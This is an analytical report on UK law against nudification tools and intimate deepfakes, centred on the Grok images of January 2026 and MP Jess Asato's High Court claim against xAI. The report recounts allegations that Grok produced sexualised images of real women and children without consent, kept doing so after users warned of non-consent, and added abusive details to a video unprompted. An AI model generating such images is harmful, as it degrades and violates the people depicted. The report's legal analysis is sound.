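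An ordinary nudification app probably falls outside section 72 even if teenagers use it on their classmates, because its maker did not build it for images of children. It can still fall under section 99 because it also works on images of adults, and that section takes its definition of a purported intimate image from the offence of creating fake nudes of adults.

Section 72, the child abuse offence, was still not in force on 28 July 2026, a month after section 99, the ban on nudification tools, took effect. The government had announced the child abuse offence ten months before it promised the ban. Making, possessing or sharing AI abuse images of children was already illegal, so the delay mattered mainly for people who built, kept or traded the AI models used to make them.

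### Enforcement since June 2026

The Home Office gave police guidance on the section 99 offence in *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) on 15 October 2026, three and a half months after the offence came into force.

Eight days earlier, IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) had reported that anonymous accounts, the need for data from platforms and international borders were hindering deepfake prosecutions. Those problems mostly concern people who make images. A business that advertises to the public and takes payments should be easier to trace than its anonymous customers, but a supplier abroad may be just as hard to bring to court.

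As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of a prosecution under section 99, or of a company withdrawing an app because of it. According to SWGfL, Sophie Mortimer of the Revenge Porn Helpline had said that the test of the government's new laws would be whether images were removed faster and whether investigations and prosecutions increased. Five months is a short time to investigate a software supplier and bring charges, so the lack of cases does not yet show that the ban has failed.

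## Does the ban reach chatbots such as Grok, and what is Asato asking for now?

Section 99 may cover Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, but no court has ruled on this. Ministers aimed the ban at tools for making intimate images, while Grok can write, search the web and make many kinds of image. The best-known misuse of Grok, which targeted Asato among others, came in January 2026, more than five months before the ban took effect. She is now suing xAI under privacy and data protection law.

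### The Grok images of January 2026

In December 2025, xAI launched an image feature that let users of the social network X ask Grok to put a woman in a photograph into a bikini. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children, in the 11 days before X limited the feature to paying users (Computer Weekly, *Lucie Audibert, solicitor in MP Jess Asato's Grok case*, 2026).

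The Center classified a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the result to the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made in that period, so its figure for children is based on only about 100 images. It counted people in swimwear as sexualised and did not examine users' prompts. The estimate of three million is therefore a fair measure of how much sexualised material Grok was producing, but not a count of real women undressed without their consent.

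In a post on 6 January, Asato called these images a form of sexual assault and said they were meant to humiliate women, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). From about 11 January, users prompted Grok to make similar images of her, including bikini pictures and a video that depicted a sexual assault and was based on a television interview she had given.

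Westminster Brief's *Social Media* (2026) carries the statement that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, made to the Commons on 12 January. She said the government would make creating intimate deepfakes a priority offence and bring the offence into force that week, though it did not begin until 6 February. She said the Crime and Policing Bill would contain the promised ban on nudification tools. She accused X of "monetising abuse" by keeping the image feature for paying subscribers. Her Conservative shadow saw some use in the paywall, because names and bank details would help to identify anyone who misused Grok.

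Asato welcomed the ban and told MPs that she had been "stripped into a bikini by AI on X" that weekend, adding that many victims had suffered much worse. She asked Kendall to work with industry on AI watermarking and on a way for people to flag that their pictures must not be manipulated without consent. Kendall offered her a meeting but did not commit to either idea, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Liz Kendall and Jess Asato* (2026).

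Watermarking pictures as AI-made helps when viewers might mistake a fake for a real photograph. It would have done little for Asato, because the people asking Grok for these pictures knew they were fake. Marking photographs in advance addresses the problem more directly, but it would work only if AI developers checked for the mark and users could not remove it by taking a screenshot.

### Is a bikini picture "intimate"?

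The image offences and the ban on tools all depend on whether a picture shows someone in an "intimate state". The College of Policing says this includes sexual acts and exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts. Section 66D of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* treats these parts as exposed if they are visible through wet or transparent clothing, or if all that covers them is underwear or something that obscures them about as much.

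The definition mentions underwear but not swimwear. A prosecutor could argue that a bikini covers about the same area as underwear, so the rule on obscured parts applies. A defence lawyer could reply that Parliament meant that rule for blurring or black bars over a naked body, and that ordinary beach photographs would otherwise count as intimate. The prosecutor's reading seems closer to the wording, but a court might not agree.

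In the January debate, Kendall said the content on X was illegal, and her examples included women in bikinis who were tied up and gagged. Her opposition counterpart said that some of the imagery "sits in a legal grey area". They could both be right, about different images. An image showing a transparent bikini or a sexual act meets the definition, but it is arguable whether one showing a plain bikini does.

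Whether plain bikini pictures count as intimate matters for tools as well as users, because section 99 borrows its definition from the offence of creating fake nudes. If they don't count, a company could sell a tool that makes only bikini pictures without breaking the ban. In mid-January, xAI said it had blocked users from generating people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal", according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). In Britain, that promise covers bikini pictures only if the law prohibits making them.

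### Could prosecutors use section 99 against xAI?

Prosecutors would have to show that xAI supplied Grok "for use as" a generator of intimate images, and the company could point to Grok's other uses. The prosecutors' best evidence might be xAI's instructions to the model. Asato's lawyers allege that xAI told Grok it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and should "assume good intent", according to JURIST. If that is right, xAI would find it harder to argue that the images were an unforeseen misuse of a general tool.

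xAI's location is probably the bigger obstacle. The offence's overseas rule does not cover an American company such as xAI, although the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) describes the offence as "extra-territorial in scope". Prosecutors would have to argue that xAI supplies Grok in England, and they could rely only on what the company has done since 29 June 2026.

### What the Online Safety Act adds

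Regulation avoids some of these problems because it can apply to a foreign company that serves British users. Ministers strengthened it in three ways during 2026.

The first change was to make creating and requesting intimate deepfakes priority offences. Hanson and Levitt confirmed in February that the government intended to do this. Priority status requires platforms to guard against these offences without waiting for a report.

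Parliament also required platforms to have systems for removing intimate images as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 48 hours after a report, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) adds that companies must prevent people from uploading the images again. The wording reproduced by Parallel Parliament requires "proportionate systems and processes", so missing one deadline would not necessarily break the law.

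A 48-hour deadline helps only if the platform accepts that the picture is intimate. Asato reported images of herself to X, which replied that they did not breach its standards, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour MP Wants Tech-Facilitated Violence Against Women Defined In Law* (2026). She said there was then "nowhere else for me to go". X could respond on time to a report about a bikini picture and still give the same answer.

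The remaining change concerns chatbots. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the Online Safety Act did not cover a chatbot if it let people interact only with the chatbot itself, did not search the internet and could not generate pornography. Even when the Act covered a chatbot, its rules on illegal content did not apply to many of the images the chatbot made for a single user. Ofcom could investigate Grok's pictures on X, where users shared them with each other, but not the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok app.

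This left an odd gap, since the same company's model could make the same picture in either place. MLex reported in April that chatbots were "set to be brought into scope" of the rules on illegal content. By October, PoliticsHome was reporting that the government had extended those rules to chatbots.

### Ofcom's investigation and xAI's response

Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, a week after first contacting the company. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to block the site in the UK. Kendall told MPs that day that the investigation "must not take months and months".

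Ofcom's investigation into X was still open nine months later. In a 14 October update to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom said it would concentrate on X's duties to protect people from illegal content. It set aside the duties to protect children from pornography after X fixed a fault in its age checks, without deciding whether X had broken those duties. Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding against X, and it promised another update before the end of the year.

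Narrowing the case may help Ofcom finish it, and a rushed decision could fail if X challenged it in court. But the delay is a poor sign for victims who depend on the regulator, because X already had these duties when the images appeared. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened a separate investigation into X and xAI in February, covering both how xAI developed Grok and how people used it.

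Musk responded to the pressure on X by saying that the UK wanted to suppress free speech, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026). This is a serious objection to blocking a site that about 20 million people in Britain use, but a much weaker one to stopping a chatbot from making sexual images of a woman without her consent.

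xAI said it had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity and restricted Grok's image editing in January. Reuters found in early February that Grok still produced sexualised images, even when users warned that the people shown did not consent, according to Claims Journal. In July xAI sued an American man whom it accused of using Grok to create child abuse material. That lawsuit fits the company's general position that the user is responsible for what Grok makes.

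### Asato's claim against xAI

Asato filed a claim at the High Court in London on 3 June 2026. Slaughter and May believe it is the first claim in English law over non-consensual intimate deepfakes. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said he was "100% behind" her, according to Quartz (2026).

She is not suing under the ban or the Online Safety Act. The ban was not yet in force, and her solicitor Lucie Audibert told Computer Weekly that the Online Safety Act gives victims no right to sue when a company breaches it. Asato relies instead on two older areas of law:

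- Misuse of private information is a civil wrong that protects people who have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Her lawyers argue that she has one in an image that looks exactly like her and whose purpose is to degrade her.
- Data protection law governs what organisations do with information about identifiable people. Her lawyers say that xAI was the "controller", meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and that it failed to use hers fairly and lawfully or to build in proper safeguards.

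The detailed case Asato filed in July focuses on how xAI built Grok. Besides the permissive instructions, JURIST reports allegations that xAI had weakened earlier safety filters and that Grok added abusive details to the video without any user asking for them. Her solicitor, Ravi Naik, said design decisions "should carry legal consequences", according to The Next Web's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026).

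The allegation about added details could matter a great deal. xAI can say that the user was the author when the model produces an abusive scene the user requested, but that is much harder to argue about details the user never requested.

Asato wants damages and a declaration that xAI acted unlawfully. She also wants an order requiring xAI to delete every copy of the images, stop training on her data and adopt "effective and permanent technical measures" so that Grok cannot generate images of her. These measures may be difficult to carry out, because Grok would need some way of recognising her. They would also protect only Asato, although a judgment in her favour would help other victims to bring claims.

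### The company's defence

xAI, which has since changed its name to SpaceXSI, denies liability in a defence dated 29 October. According to Claims Journal, it says it removed the images that breached its terms, including the assault video. It argues that reasonable people would see the remaining pictures as "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", so Asato could have no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. On data protection, it says that it did not determine the content of users' prompts. It also says she is not entitled to the order she wants.

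xAI's privacy argument has some force, because an obvious fake, unlike a stolen photograph, reveals nothing about a person's body. English courts have protected false information before, and in *McKennitt v Ash* (2006) the Court of Appeal said the test is whether information is private, not whether it is true. But people might believe a false story about someone's health, whereas xAI says nobody would believe these pictures. Asato's best answer is that the pictures are humiliating even if nobody believes them. A court might accept that and still decide that privacy law is the wrong remedy for humiliation.

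Her data protection claim looks stronger because it does not depend on whether anyone was fooled. The photographs and interview that went into Grok were real and gave information about an identifiable woman. The dispute is more about how far xAI, rather than the user, decided how they were used. Asato said on 19 November that the company "wants to have it both ways". She says it admits building the model, rewriting users' requests to add graphic details and publishing the results from an account it controls, while claiming to be a neutral bystander.

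The court could reject Asato's privacy claim because the pictures were obviously fake, without deciding who was responsible for making them. The Next Web's *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (2026) therefore goes too far in suggesting that a loss would confirm that responsibility stops at the user. A win could have wider effects. Slaughter and May suggest that courts might later extend developers' liability to other wrongs, and mention American defamation claims over AI-generated statements.

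The defence is the latest public step in the case, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

### What else Asato wants

Asato made further demands in an October 2026 interview with PoliticsHome, including a legal definition of technology-facilitated violence against women and girls. This could give the police, regulators and companies a common way to recognise and record abuse, including pictures that fall just outside the meaning of "intimate". But Parliament would have to attach duties or penalties to the definition to give it effect, and one broad enough to cover new kinds of abuse might be too vague for a criminal offence.

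She also wants to make Ofcom's guidance on protecting women and girls compulsory. "Nobody's following it", she said, partly because it lacks "statutory teeth". Kendall said in January that she was prepared to go further if companies did not adopt the guidance, so Asato is asking the government to act on that threat. Voluntary guidance can be general, but a company facing a fine needs to know exactly what it must do. Ofcom would have to rewrite some of the guidance as firm rules and enforce them faster than it has enforced the existing duties against X.

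Asato's third proposal is a body to assess individual cases and gather evidence of breaches across platforms. Ofcom cannot investigate individual complaints, and she argues that it therefore cannot see the full extent of the harm. Her own experience with X supports this, as does the takedown service that her law firm, AWO, set up in June. Audibert told Computer Weekly that a "substantial number" of people had contacted the service, and that platforms responded better once lawyers were involved. Peers proposed an advocacy body for children while the Online Safety Act was going through Parliament, but the proposal failed.

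A new body would cost money and might duplicate the work of the Revenge Porn Helpline. If it could only ask platforms to remove pictures, X could refuse, as it refused Asato. A new body is still probably the most useful of the three proposals, because the other measures give victims nowhere to take a dispute with a platform.

In June she called for the law to reach suppliers outside the UK, which would close the gap that may protect xAI from section 99. xAI has at least filed a defence to her lawsuit in London, which suggests that this change could work against large companies. In March an Amsterdam court also made an order against xAI over these images in the Netherlands, according to JURIST. But an anonymous website with no business or reputation to protect could ignore a British court.

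Another approach would be to give people rights over their own likeness, as the Danish government proposed in 2025 when it sought to use copyright law to protect people's faces, bodies and voices from realistic AI imitations. Such a right would overlap with Asato's January idea of letting people mark their photographs, but they wouldn't have to do anything beforehand. Victims would no longer have to prove that a picture was intimate or revealed something private. The law would need exceptions for satire and news, which matter especially for politicians, and victims who can't afford a lawyer might still be unable to use it.

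The government that replaced Starmer's has not publicly adopted these proposals. Its spokesperson told PoliticsHome in October that it stood with Asato and "every victim of intimate image abuse", and pointed to the 48-hour rule and personal liability for senior managers whose companies fail to comply.
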